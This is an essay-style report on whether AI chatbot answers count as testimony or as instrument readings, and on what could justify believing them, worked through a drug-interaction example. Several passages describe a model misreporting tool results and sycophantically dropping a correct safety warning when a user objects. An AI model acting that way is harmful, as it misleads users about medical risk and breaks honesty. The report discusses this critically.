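# AI outputs as testimony and the justification of believing machines

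## Learning from what others say, and how AI systems come to answer

In philosophy, testimony is anything one party tells another, in speech or writing, considered as a source of belief. It includes not only statements in court but also a neighbour's mention that the shop is shut, a textbook, or a letter from the tax office. The party who tells is called the testifier, and the party who is told is called the hearer, even when reading. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask when a hearer ought to believe a testifier and when that belief amounts to knowledge.

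Philosophers developed their accounts of testimony with human testifiers in mind. AI systems now answer questions in ordinary sentences, and people believe the answers much as they would believe a person, although nobody may have written, checked or even thought the sentence on the screen. It is unclear how far the accounts apply to these answers, and what could justify believing the answers if the accounts do not apply.

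Many people already get information from AI systems. In Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 US adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information and 20% use them to get medical advice. Sixty percent read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so AI answers also reach people who don't use chatbots. Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026) reports that the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, surveyed people in nine countries and found that 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. A third of those who get news from chatbots ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

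This report uses one example throughout, called the medicine case. A user who knows no pharmacology asks an AI system whether it is safe to take two particular medicines together. The system correctly answers that it is not. The user believes the answer and avoids harm, but it is hard to say what, if anything, made that belief reasonable.

### What people know from others

Very little of what anyone knows is first-hand. People who have never been to Tokyo know that it exists from maps, news reports and other people. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that people depend on others even for basic facts about themselves. Nobody remembers being born, so people learn from others when they were born and who their biological parents are. Scientists likewise accept most theories and data on the word of colleagues, and even in their own experiments they trust the labels on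 the chemicals.

Any community that relies on testimony needs some way to decide which reports to believe. The early Royal Society, the scientific academy of 17th-century England, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, "on no man's word", but its members often relied on reports. According to the historian Steven Shapin, whose account Lipton discusses, they generally believed gentlemen, because they supposed that gentlemen had no motive to lie and would lose their honour if they did. Lipton objects that this account gives too little weight to competence, since an honest gentleman can still be wrong.

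Most philosophers today nevertheless count testimony as an important source of knowledge, Gelfert (2018) reports in *Testimony*. David Hume wrote in the 18th century that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers disagree about how and when testimony provides knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two cases. In the first, a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you are plainly entitled to believe it. In the second, a stranger tells you the same thing, and you have no reason to trust or doubt them. Reductionists say that you need some further evidence of the stranger's trustworthiness to be entitled to believe it, while anti-reductionists say that having no grounds for doubt is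 enough. An AI system falls somewhere between the friend and the stranger, because users may have consulted it hundreds of times without finding out, on most of those occasions, whether the answer was right.

### Justification, knowledge, reliability, defeaters

Justification makes a belief reasonable or well founded, whether or not the belief is true. A traveller who reads on the station board that the train leaves from platform 4 is justified in believing it, even if staff moved the train a minute ago and the board has not been updated. Believing it because four is a lucky number would not be justified, even if the train were standing there.

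Knowledge also requires truth, since nobody can know that the train is at platform 4 when it is at platform 6. The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief, but since Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, many philosophers have thought that this is not enough. Suppose someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Their belief about the time is true, and it is reasonable because clocks are usually right. Yet most people would hesitate to call it knowledge, because it is true by accident. In the medicine case, the user's belief would be just as accidental if the system would have answered "no" for any two medicines.

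Reliability is the share of a source's answers that are true, for a stated kind of question and stated conditions. A single figure without those two qualifications means little, because a source's reliability can vary by subject. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, friends are very good at telling the truth about which music they like, but some of them are much worse on politics.

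A defeater is a reason for doubt that removes or weakens a justification one would otherwise have. Suppose an acquaintance tells you that a café is open. If you then see that the café is dark, you have evidence that the claim is false. If you learn instead that the acquaintance is a habitual liar, a kind of case Rowley mentions in *Social Epistemology*, you lose your reason for believing the claim but gain no evidence that the café is closed.

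These definitions leave open where justification comes from, and philosophers have long disagreed about this. On one kind of theory, it depends on reasons that the believer has and could cite, such as "I read it on the board, and the board is usually right." On the other kind, called reliabilism, it depends on the process that produced the belief. Alvin Goldman is the best-known defender of this view. If the process generally leads to true beliefs, the belief is justified, even if the believer cannot explain the process and has never thought about it. Reliabilists' favourite example is ordinary perception. Someone who sees a bird in a tree is justified in believing that it is there, even without a theory of vision.

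The two theories can imply different conclusions about whether a belief taken from a machine is justified. Suppose Anna and Ben ask the medicine question on screens that look alike and read the same correct answer. Anna's system is highly accurate about medicines. Someone has tampered with Ben's, so that its answers about medicines are right only half the time, and Ben has no way of noticing. If justification depends on the reasons a person can cite, their beliefs are equally justified, because they could cite the same reasons. If it depends on the process that produced the belief, only Anna's belief is justified.

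Both verdicts have problems. It seems harsh to call Ben's belief unjustified when he has been as careful as Anna. This is a small version of a standard objection to reliabilism, in which a demon feeds someone a lifetime of false experiences and the victim's beliefs still seem reasonable. But a theory that requires citable reasons has to explain how small children can be justified in believing their parents when they could hardly defend doing so. It also ignores the difference between Anna's system and Ben's, which is what matters to someone about to swallow two pills. The theories may answer separate questions, one about whether a person has believed responsibly and the other about whether a way of forming beliefs is any good. People who rely on human testimony often meet both standards or neither, but a machine's user can easily meet one without the other.

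### How an AI system produces an answer

How a system produces its answers matters on the reliabilist view, and it also matters on a theory of citable reasons, since a user who understands the process has more to cite. The core of a current system is a language model, which is a network with a vast number of adjustable values that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A program compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually followed, then shifts the values slightly so that this word would have received a higher probability. Training at this stage aims to minimize the average penalty, where the penalty for each word is −log *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about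 0.7 if *p* was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

That formula has no term for truth, so learning to reproduce a widespread error lowers the penalty just as learning a widespread truth does. The model is connected to the facts only through the people who wrote the text. If many documents warn against combining two medicines, this is mostly because doctors and pharmacologists found that the combination harms people, and a model that has learned to continue such documents well will put a high probability on a warning. This connection will tend to be weakest where few people have written on a subject or many have written nonsense.

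In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe the chatbots of 2023, when this first stage explained more of what a user saw than it does now. The version of ChatGPT they discuss could not search the web. When one of them asked it in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, it answered 1802, while Google's search engine gave 1503. Their description of a chatbot as a statistical engine for predicting words fits that system well enough, but it leaves out several steps that current systems take.

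After the first stage of training, a model only continues text, and may follow a question with three more questions. To make it answer, developers train it on sample conversations and then on feedback from people, who compare alternative answers and mark the better one. Developers use these judgments to build a scoring program, and they adjust the model so that its answers score higher. This ties answers to what the raters approved of. A rater's judgment brings a fact into the training if the rater looked up the two medicines in a reference work, but only a preference for a fluent, careful tone if the rater went by how the answer sounded.

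Some of the feedback is automatic. A program can compare the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution, or run a piece of computer code and see whether it works. Such checks tie the training to facts that don't depend on what anyone has written about them. They are harder to create in medicine, where a program can't test an answer on a patient. Developers can instead compare answers with a key that physicians wrote, or have another language model grade them against written criteria. But the key is itself testimony, and the grading model learned most of what it uses to grade from text.

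Many current systems generate a long stretch of working before they answer a question. For the medicine question, this text might identify the active ingredient behind each brand name, then how the body breaks each one down, then whether one slows the removal of the other. The model produces the working word by word, and each line becomes part of the text from which it generates the next. Developers reinforce this through the feedback just described, by rewarding the model when its working leads to correct results. This working can expose a contradiction or reach a conclusion that no single document contains. It may be enough to answer a question in mathematics, but in pharmacology it adds no new observations, so a mistaken premise about how the body handles a drug can make the answer wrong even when the reasoning is flawless.

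The last step is search and tool use. The model generates a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model is continuing. A web search returns more text, but this text bears on the question, may be recent, and has a publisher whose page the user can open. A calculator returns a computed result, so the model does not have to predict it. A database of drug interactions returns a result that is as reliable as the database. A measuring device, such as a glucose monitor, can even give the system a current reading. In each case, the model still has to generate the final answer, and it can misreport what the tool returned.

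Training on text and ordinary reasoning about the world tie an answer to what people have written, while calculations and measurements tie it to something else. Feedback and search can do either, depending on what the raters checked and what the search found. Relying on what people have written need not count heavily against an answer. A pharmacist who gives the same warning has probably never seen the two medicines interact, and learned that they do from lectures and reference works, much as Lipton's chemist learned the contents of the bottle from the label.

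The reliability of the process is hard to state because an AI system can reach the same answer in different ways. A "no" might come from the training text alone, from a minute of reasoning, or from a database record the system had just looked up, and users do not always see which. This is a case of an old difficulty for reliabilists, the generality problem. Any belief results from a process that one can describe broadly or narrowly, and the reliability changes with the description. "Asking an AI", "asking an AI about medicines" and "asking this AI about medicines with its search switched on" all describe what the user did. They may have quite different rates of true answers, and reliabilism by itself does not determine which one counts.

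### What the medicine case leaves open

Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer, listed questions about chatbots as sources of testimony in Communications of the ACM. Who is the testifier, and does it have to be human, or a single human? Does the chatbot know or believe what it puts on the screen? Does agreement among the many people who wrote the training text amount to a justification? Hill suggests that, in any event, a user at least learns what a lot of people say on the topic. This fits an answer drawn from the training text alone, but fits much less well when the answer comes from a calculation or a database record.

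The medicine case raises all of Hill's questions. The user may be doing something like consulting a pharmacist or something more like reading a thermometer, and the grounds for believing the answer would differ. If the answer is testimony, the testifier could be the company that built the system, the people who wrote the training text, or the system itself.

A user who knows no pharmacology cannot follow how the system reached its answer and will struggle to tell a good source from a bad one. It is unclear whether such a user, knowing that these systems sometimes make things up, may simply believe the answer or should first look for evidence that the system is reliable. The easiest check is to ask a second AI system, but it may share the first one's faults. Another question is how far the answer should override what the user already thought, for example if a relative has taken both medicines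 for years without harm. It is also unclear who, if anyone, would have been at fault if the system had wrongly answered "yes" and the user had taken the pills.

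## Is an AI's answer testimony or an instrument reading?

A pharmacist's warning is evidence because someone who knows about medicines decided to give it, whereas a thermometer's reading is evidence because the liquid in the tube rises with the temperature, which involves no decision. The user in the medicine case got a warning in words, like the pharmacist's, but it came from a device.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg distinguishes the two. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) adopts his definitions, on which a person forms an instrument-based belief by relying on an instrument's output or "read-out", and a testimony-based belief by relying on another speaker's testimony. The difference affects who has to supply the justification. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) explains that, for Goldberg, relying on a thermometer is only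 as reasonable as the user's own grounds for doing so, such as its track record or the maker's reputation. But if the pharmacist has good reasons for the warning, those reasons also help to support the customer's belief, even though the customer has never heard them. If an AI's answer is only an instrument reading, its user has no such additional support.

### Definitions of testimony

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts asserting a declarative sentence to somebody as testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* mostly uses the rough idea that one party told another something, and allows that the teller could be a reliable robot without free will. Stricter definitions set further conditions on what the speaker must do.

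C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book *Testimony* set off much of the modern debate, gave three conditions. A speaker testifies that *p* by stating it if and only if:

1. the statement is evidence that *p*, and the speaker offers it as evidence;
2. the speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to state truly that *p*;
3. the statement bears on some disputed or unresolved question, and the speaker directs it to people who need evidence on the matter.

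This rules out a lot of bad testimony. Someone who knows nothing about medicines but confidently tells a friend that two of them are safe together would not be testifying, because they lack competence. Peter Graham's 1997 definition depends instead on what the speaker believes and intends. The speaker must offer the statement as evidence, intend the audience to believe that the speaker has the relevant competence, authority or credentials, and believe that the statement bears on an open question and that the audience needs evidence on it. Under this definition, the ignorant speaker does testify, though badly. But Graham's definition is harder for machines to satisfy. A language model's output might well be evidence about medicines, and the model might be competent in some sense, but only something with beliefs and intentions can meet Graham's conditions.

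Jennifer Lackey bases her definition of testimony on the idea that it is both something a speaker does and something a hearer learns from. As Freiman (2024) sets it out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, a speaker testifies that *p* by an act of communication if and only if, at least partly because of the act's communicable content, either the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information that *p*, or a hearer reasonably takes the act as conveying it. The second alternative covers cases like Sylvia Plath's diaries, which she did not write to inform the people who now read them. It seems to fit the medicine case too, since the user reasonably takes the answer as conveying that the two medicines don't mix. But Lackey also holds that people acquire testimonial beliefs only from persons, because persons have intentions, desires, goals and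 motives. She counts nonhuman animals as persons in this sense.

Graham (2022) replies in *Testimony is not disjunctive* that the word expresses more than one concept. Another of Graham's distinctions, from *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, is more useful for AI. Graham describes ordinary telling as a kind of handshake. The speaker offers a belief. The hearer works out what the speaker wants them to believe, and supposes that an honest speaker must believe it too and that a competent speaker who believes it must have a reason. A belief is testimony-based when the hearer accepts the offer in this way. Graham also recognizes a wider class, comprehension-based beliefs, which people form by understanding a message, whether or not anyone made them such an offer. Graham takes this class to be the real subject of the epistemology of testimony.

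The user's belief in the medicine case belongs to the wider class, since the user had to understand a sentence to form it. But it is testimony-based only if there is someone, or something, that the user can reasonably assume is honest and competent.

### From the thermometer to the language model

A thermometer that displays 38.2 fails Coady's and Graham's conditions for testimony because nobody states anything. A talking clock assembles "ten past four" from recorded pieces, but the evidence still comes from its mechanism, so words alone can't turn a reading into testimony. The clock might count under Lackey's second alternative taken by itself, although she restricts testimony to persons.

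If a member of staff records "the 9.15 will leave from platform 4" in the morning and a machine repeats it until the train goes, a person has testified and the machine passes the message on, like the phone in Freiman's example that reads out a text from a brother. Other station announcements are put together by inserting the station, the platform and the number of minutes into a fixed sentence. An employee may have recorded the pieces years ago, but nobody ever stated that this train would leave from this platform.

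Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic announcements "fake testimony", because they "sound like a live human voice making statements, but are no such thing". But she adds that travellers who learn an announcement is automatic don't lose their basis for believing it. She thinks it matters that the announcement relays what is known. At a station, somebody usually does know the platform, because somebody assigned it.

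That is less certain with a navigation voice. The software might infer that road 31 is closed from phones that have stopped moving, before anyone has reported it. A language model's developers did not write even the frame of its sentences, and they could not list the questions it will answer. But unlike a clock, it learned from an enormous amount of human testimony. So these examples do not form a steady progression from instrument to person. The language model sounds the most human, but the recorded staff message has a much better claim to be testimony, and the clock has a simpler connection to the facts.

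*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a model trained on text as inheriting the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier. On this account, the human history behind an answer supports it only if people's corrections survive both the selection of texts and the training. Suppose doctors once thought two medicines were safe together and later withdrew that advice. Including the withdrawal in the training text helps only if the model's answers reflect it.

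### Intentions, norms and trust

According to Freiman, people usually don't count machines as testifiers because they assume that a testifier must have intentions, be open to assessment by norms, and be a possible object of trust. If testimony has all these requirements, a machine that fails to meet even one doesn't testify.

Duncan Pritchard expresses the assumption that testimony is intentional when he describes its paradigm case as the intentional transfer of a belief from one agent to another. Diaries are an obvious objection, because their writers may not intend to tell anyone anything. Billy Wheeler adds eavesdropping, where the listener learns something the speaker didn't want to tell them, and notes that Lackey doesn't even require testifiers to believe what they say. Wheeler asks why an instrument can't testify if so little of the speaker's state of mind is necessary.

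These cases show only that a testifier need not intend to inform the particular person who hears or reads the words, which is less than Wheeler needs. The diarist and the overheard speaker still meant something by their words, and whoever reads or overhears them relies on that. A more direct objection is that some machines may have intentions, or states that play the same role, as Wheeler has argued for certain robots. That objection depends on disputed questions about the minds of AI systems, which a definition of testimony can't settle.

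Goldberg holds that a testifier must be open to "full-blooded normative assessment" as a rational and responsible agent. When a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view by arguing that assertion is an action and that only a moral agent can give reasons by asserting something. If nobody can hold machines responsible for what they do, then nobody can hold them to account for the worth of their outputs. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who publicly assert something should stake some reputation on it.

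Wheeler answers with an analogy. Jim, a burglar, sells a stolen diamond to Jill, a trader. Jim broke the rules against stealing, while Jill may have broken the rules against dealing in stolen goods, or no rules if Jim deceived her. Wheeler thinks testifiers and believers are likewise subject to separate norms, and that only the believer's norms determine whether a belief is justified. Another reply is that people can assess the makers of an instrument even if they can't assess the instrument. Goldberg later accepted part of this, but testimony still differs from an instrument reading. Someone who tells you that the clinic is open vouches for that specific claim, while the maker of a thermometer vouches for its general reliability and not for a reading of 38.2 on a particular evening.

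Freiman and Miller challenge this difference with the example of a policeman who wants to know how his wife is. His question passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and the answer "she's fine" comes back the same way. The messengers vouch only for passing the words on correctly, yet this is testimony. But the answer originates with the wife, who does vouch for being fine. In the medicine case, there may be no such person. The company may stake its reputation on how often the system is right, as a thermometer maker does, without anyone there having considered these two medicines.

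The assumption about trust goes back to Annette Baier's remark that people can betray those who trust them, while artifacts can only disappoint. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, likewise reserves trust for agents who can be held accountable, and worries that scientists now depend on AI applications that are not agents. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, without trusting it, because what they need is good evidence that it is reliable.

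Wheeler and Philip Nickel question whether machines can only disappoint. When an automatic message tells a caller that they are third in line, the designers may have chosen that number to keep people from hanging up. Car makers set speedometers to show more than the true speed. In both cases, the machine works as intended and its designers are deceiving people. Trust may not be necessary for human testimony either. People readily believe a company they distrust when it admits that its product is dangerous.

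Christopher Green's argument does not depend on the testifier's qualities. If two beliefs have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same ability in the hearer, and feel the same to the hearer, Green sees no reason to call only one of them testimonial. But whether they have the same status is part of the dispute. If Goldberg is right, the pharmacist's reasons support the customer's belief, and a machine may have no corresponding reasons.

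The assumption about norms, more than the other two, separates current AI answers from ordinary human testimony, because an AI can give an answer that nobody has vouched for. This is a reason not to call such answers testimony, but it doesn't show that believing them is unreasonable.

### Positions in between

Freiman and Miller propose the term quasi-testimony for machine outputs that meet two conditions. The designers must have built the machine to produce the output in a way that feels sufficiently like testimony to the user, and the output must conform to an epistemic norm that depends on, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in the same situation. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can give testimony and considers a separate concept unnecessary.

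In 2023, Freiman proposed technology-based belief as a third category beside Goldberg's two. The source is non-human, as with an instrument, and the content is in natural language, as with testimony. Freiman objects that accounts of instruments focus on the device and the user's perception of it and neglect the proposition the user comes to believe. Keith Lehrer's account also requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to answer objections, which few people who consult a chatbot could do.

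In 2024 Freiman turned from the belief to the output and called it AI-testimony, under three conditions:

1. the output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it;
2. an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
3. receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a human, which is a matter of degree.

A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads fails the second condition. A virtual assistant that looks up the number of vaccine doses given so far and reports it in a sentence meets all the conditions. Freiman's final definition adds that the proposition must be true, and says that the user then obtains knowledge. Read literally, this is too broad, because Ben's tampered system, which is right about medicines half the time, would give him knowledge whenever it happened to be right. The conditions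 are more useful for defining which outputs to study than for explaining when to believe them.

In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that they work even for that. Bell imagines a student who gives several language models an essay question, picks one of the answers and hands it in as her own. Her professor detects the fraud but learns something about Soviet media from the essay. This looks like an interesting case of AI-testimony, but Freiman's second condition may exclude it because a human chose the text. Bell mainly objects that new definitions don't answer the hard questions, such as how a layperson should choose between two AI systems that disagree.

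Bell would keep the existing concept of testimony and treat AIs *as if* they were human testifiers, the way a scientist studies a system through a model. The method draws on Mary Hesse's account of analogy. The human and the AI must share observable features, those features must explain the property of interest in the human, and no known difference may prevent those features from explaining it in the AI. A layperson choosing between two human experts can look at their track records, biases and whether other experts agree with them. These bear on how likely an expert is to be right, so Bell expects them to matter for AIs too.

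The method depends on spotting the relevant differences between human testifiers and AI systems. Bell lists training data as something human testifiers lack, but doesn't think it affects this case. It could, because agreement between two systems is weaker evidence if both learned the same mistake from the same texts. The method is still a sensible way to find questions to ask, as long as people check each answer against how AI systems work.

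A related dispute is about comparing AI systems to experts. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, attacks the argument that laypeople may trust both blindly because they can't follow the reasoning of either. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, gives a reason to take this seriously, which is that instruments that learn now make inferences that used to be part of scientists' own reasoning. A program that examines scans may be calibrated like a thermometer and still do a radiologist's work, but this doesn't show that it can answer for a mistake as a radiologist can.

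### Informants and mere sources

Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker distinguish informants from sources of information, largely by how people treat them. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, quotes Fricker's version, in which informants are "epistemic agents who convey information", while sources of information are states of affairs from which an inquirer may glean something. A person can be either. A visitor who tells you it is raining is an informant, while one who comes in with a dripping umbrella is a source of information even without speaking.

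Petruzella argues that in ordinary conversation people treat AI systems as informants. People object to the systems' answers, accept corrections from them, expect consistency and get annoyed by evasion, and the systems' design invites this. The description is plausible, though Petruzella offers it as observation and not as social science. It also doesn't establish that the systems are informants, because people could be wrong to treat them this way.

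Calling an AI system an informant or an instrument can change how a user checks its answers, but not how often those answers are right. Anna's system would still be better than Ben's if everyone called both of them informants, or both of them instruments.

The natural way to check an instrument is to calibrate it by comparing its output with known values. Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, which Freiman and Miller summarize, describes early thermometers that worked on different principles and agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but disagreed in the same lukewarm bath. An AI system that gets the well-known drug interactions right may likewise be wrong about an obscure one, so the test questions have to resemble the ones people will ask.

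The natural way to check an informant's answer is to ask questions. A pharmacist can explain which ingredient causes the trouble and whether a lower dose would help. An AI system can also produce such explanations, and they are useful when they contain something the user can look up, such as the name of the ingredient. But a fluent explanation is more output from the same system, and it may not describe how the system reached its answer.

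People also wonder whether an informant is sincere. For a machine, as the call-centre message shows, this becomes a question about its design, including what the developers rewarded and whether anyone gains if users believe a falsehood. A system trained on people's approval may have learned to please them even if nobody meant it to deceive.

The same tendency makes retractions hard to interpret. When a pharmacist withdraws a warning, the customer can usually assume that the pharmacist has reconsidered and believes the new advice. Suppose the user in the medicine case objects that an aunt takes both medicines, and the system apologizes and says they are safe. If the new answer cites a fact that the first one left out, the user can check it. If the system adds only an apology, the user has learned mainly that it changes its answers when users object, and has more reason to ask a pharmacist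 than to take both medicines.

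## Can a machine assert anything, and does it matter for belief?

A pharmacist who tells a customer that two medicines are unsafe together has asserted it, and can't later deny having made the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, to assert something is to claim that it is the case. People can also use the same words without asserting them, as when someone says "if these two are unsafe together, the leaflet will mention it", which leaves open whether they are unsafe. If the "no" on the user's screen in the medicine case isn't a claim either, the user may have less reason to believe it than the customer has to believe the pharmacist.

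### What a speaker takes on

An out-of-date label on a bottle still presents something as true in a sense, as the encyclopedia points out, though nobody is asserting anything with it any more. This is a problem for defining assertion as presenting something as true. Many philosophers look instead at the responsibilities speakers take on when they assert. *The definition of assertion*, by Marsili, describes an influential view on which asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. Other people then expect the speaker to defend the claim, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported.

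Advanced chatbots meet these expectations surprisingly well, and Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give this as one reason to take machine assertion seriously. Another is that chatbots survive as products partly because their outputs are informative. Chatbots also seem to produce different kinds of output, such as questions, warnings and stories. People who complain that chatbots confabulate aren't complaining about the stories, so they seem to assume that only some outputs present things as facts.

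But many theories of assertion require a mind. On Paul Grice's account, a speaker must intend the hearer to believe something, to recognize that intention, and to believe the thing partly because of that recognition. It is doubtful that a chatbot has intentions about whether its user recognizes its intentions, but the same doubt applies to a two-year-old, and Williams and Bayne note that such accounts may be too demanding even for adults.

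Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion that depend less on the speaker's thoughts. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, because its outputs function only to be probable. They allow that a model fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what its sources support), may produce descriptions, but they argue that nobody can sanction it.

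Williams and Bayne explain why current chatbots probably can't be sanctioned in Butlin and Viebahn's sense. For Butlin and Viebahn, sanctioning a speaker requires that hearers keep track of its credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for it. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human feedback makes some models sensitive to people's judgments. But losing credibility is probably not bad for a current chatbot, since that seems to require being conscious or caring about something. Butlin and Viebahn compare the chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Hearers can track its credibility and it responds to their reports, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature.

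The example is more convincing about the word "assert" than about belief. The thermometer's owner wants accurate readings, and recalibration may produce them just as well as a fear of embarrassment would. Still, a person with a reputation to lose has a reason to be careful before speaking, even on subjects nobody has ever complained about. The button helps only when users notice errors, and someone who knows no pharmacology wouldn't notice a wrong answer about two medicines.

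Williams and Bayne think that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day is doing something like asserting, but only partly understands the words and has little idea of what a reputation is. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and put current chatbots in the same borderline region, though not for exactly the same reasons. Part of their evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that the models have something a little like beliefs. The self-cleaning thermometer has nothing like beliefs and can't explain or defend a reading, so Williams and Bayne don't have to count it as a proto-asserter.

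This is a sensible way to classify chatbots, but it doesn't determine how much we should believe them. A parent believes a child who says "zoo!" mainly because it fits what the parent knows about the child and the day. The user in the medicine case has no such background knowledge.

### Respect for the hearer

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses an example to show that conversation is a joint activity with obligations. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help. They say yes and begin to explain, but you say you were just curious and wish them luck. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's conversational goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. If the goal is to find the right platform, a respectful speaker tries to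 identify it correctly.

Almotahari argues that current language models can't assert anything. On this account, a speaker can assert something only if they can pass on knowledge in the way that assertions do when everything goes well, which requires the ability to cooperate. Almotahari holds that current models lack this ability because they can't have discursive respect.

The claim that chatbots can't have discursive respect rests on reciprocity. In a joint undertaking, someone who benefits from another's respect and gives none back is free-riding. You owe a person an apology or an explanation if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no respect for you, because otherwise you would have owed it some in return.

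This doesn't quite follow. You may owe the chatbot nothing because nothing you do can hurt it. Almotahari suggests that discursive respect is owed only to those whom disrespect can harm. But a system that can't be harmed in that way could still be disposed to fit its answers to what users need to know. Almotahari would reply that such a disposition isn't respect, because it creates no obligation to return it. That may be right about respect, but the user in the medicine case needs a true answer that fits the question.

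Almotahari accepts that people can get knowledge from a reliable system that asserts nothing, and compares this to macaques informing one another through reliable signals. A hearer who discovers that a human speaker didn't care about getting things right can also still learn from them, given independent evidence that what they said was reliable. If chatbots are indifferent in this way, their users need such evidence from the start.

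### Pretending that the chatbot speaks

If chatbots don't assert anything, it is puzzling that people talk with them so easily. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) explains this as a kind of make-believe. On widely accepted theories of meaning, words mean something because a speaker has certain intentions or follows certain conventions. Mallory thinks that current chatbots do neither, so their outputs are literally meaningless, but that users treat these outputs as the words of a fictional character.

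Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He thought such programs could induce delusions. Mallory doubts that the secretary was deluded. If she had believed she was among the first people to meet a new kind of intelligent being, she might have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely absorbed in a fiction, as theatregoers are when they cry at a character's death, and didn't want a colleague watching.

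Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks people use a pocket calculator in much the same way, by treating it as if it answered questions. They needn't be aware of pretending. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, compare this to a friend who, without thinking of the Greek hunter, tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there.

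Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account makes a chatbot merely a more convincing prop than a calculator, when it seems much closer to being a real speaker. They have a point, especially if models have belief-like states. But Mallory is right to keep the meaning of an output separate from its reliability. People can play the same game with a Ouija board as with a voice assistant, but only the assistant is a good way to find out the capital of Burkina Faso, because the two produce their words differently.

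### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady think that much more depends on assertion. Their argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to act, and in particular to take responsibility for justifying the claim to other people.
2. Only a moral agent can have this responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines can't assert anything or testify.
5. So a machine's outputs, taken by themselves, give nobody a reason to believe anything.

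Sparrow and Flenady take the first step of their argument from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On his view, someone who says that a thing is made entirely of copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Some of these commitments are practical. A two-year-old who says that the house is on fire, but doesn't think to grab a favourite toy and run, hasn't grasped what the sentence means. Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT can state what follows from something's being red but can't stop at a red light. That contrast is weaker now that driverless cars stop at red lights, though the cars still can't be held responsible for failing to stop.

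Sparrow and Flenady rely on a wide consensus that machines are not moral agents. They explain this by arguing that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that people recognize such feelings through faces and bodies, which machines lack. Readers who reject this explanation can still accept the argument if they agree that machines can't be responsible.

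The second step is easier to question. Having to give reasons for a claim is not obviously the same as being open to moral blame for it. A chatbot can give reasons when a user challenges it, and other people can judge whether those reasons are good. Sparrow and Flenady would say that the chatbot has still committed itself to nothing, which seems right if being committed to a claim means being accountable for it.

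Even if the first four steps are sound, the last one doesn't follow. A thermometer asserts nothing, but a parent who reads 38.2 on it has a reason to believe the child has a fever. Smoke is likewise a reason to believe there is a fire. Getting from "machines can't assert" to "their outputs are no reason to believe anything" requires assuming that only assertions give reasons for belief.

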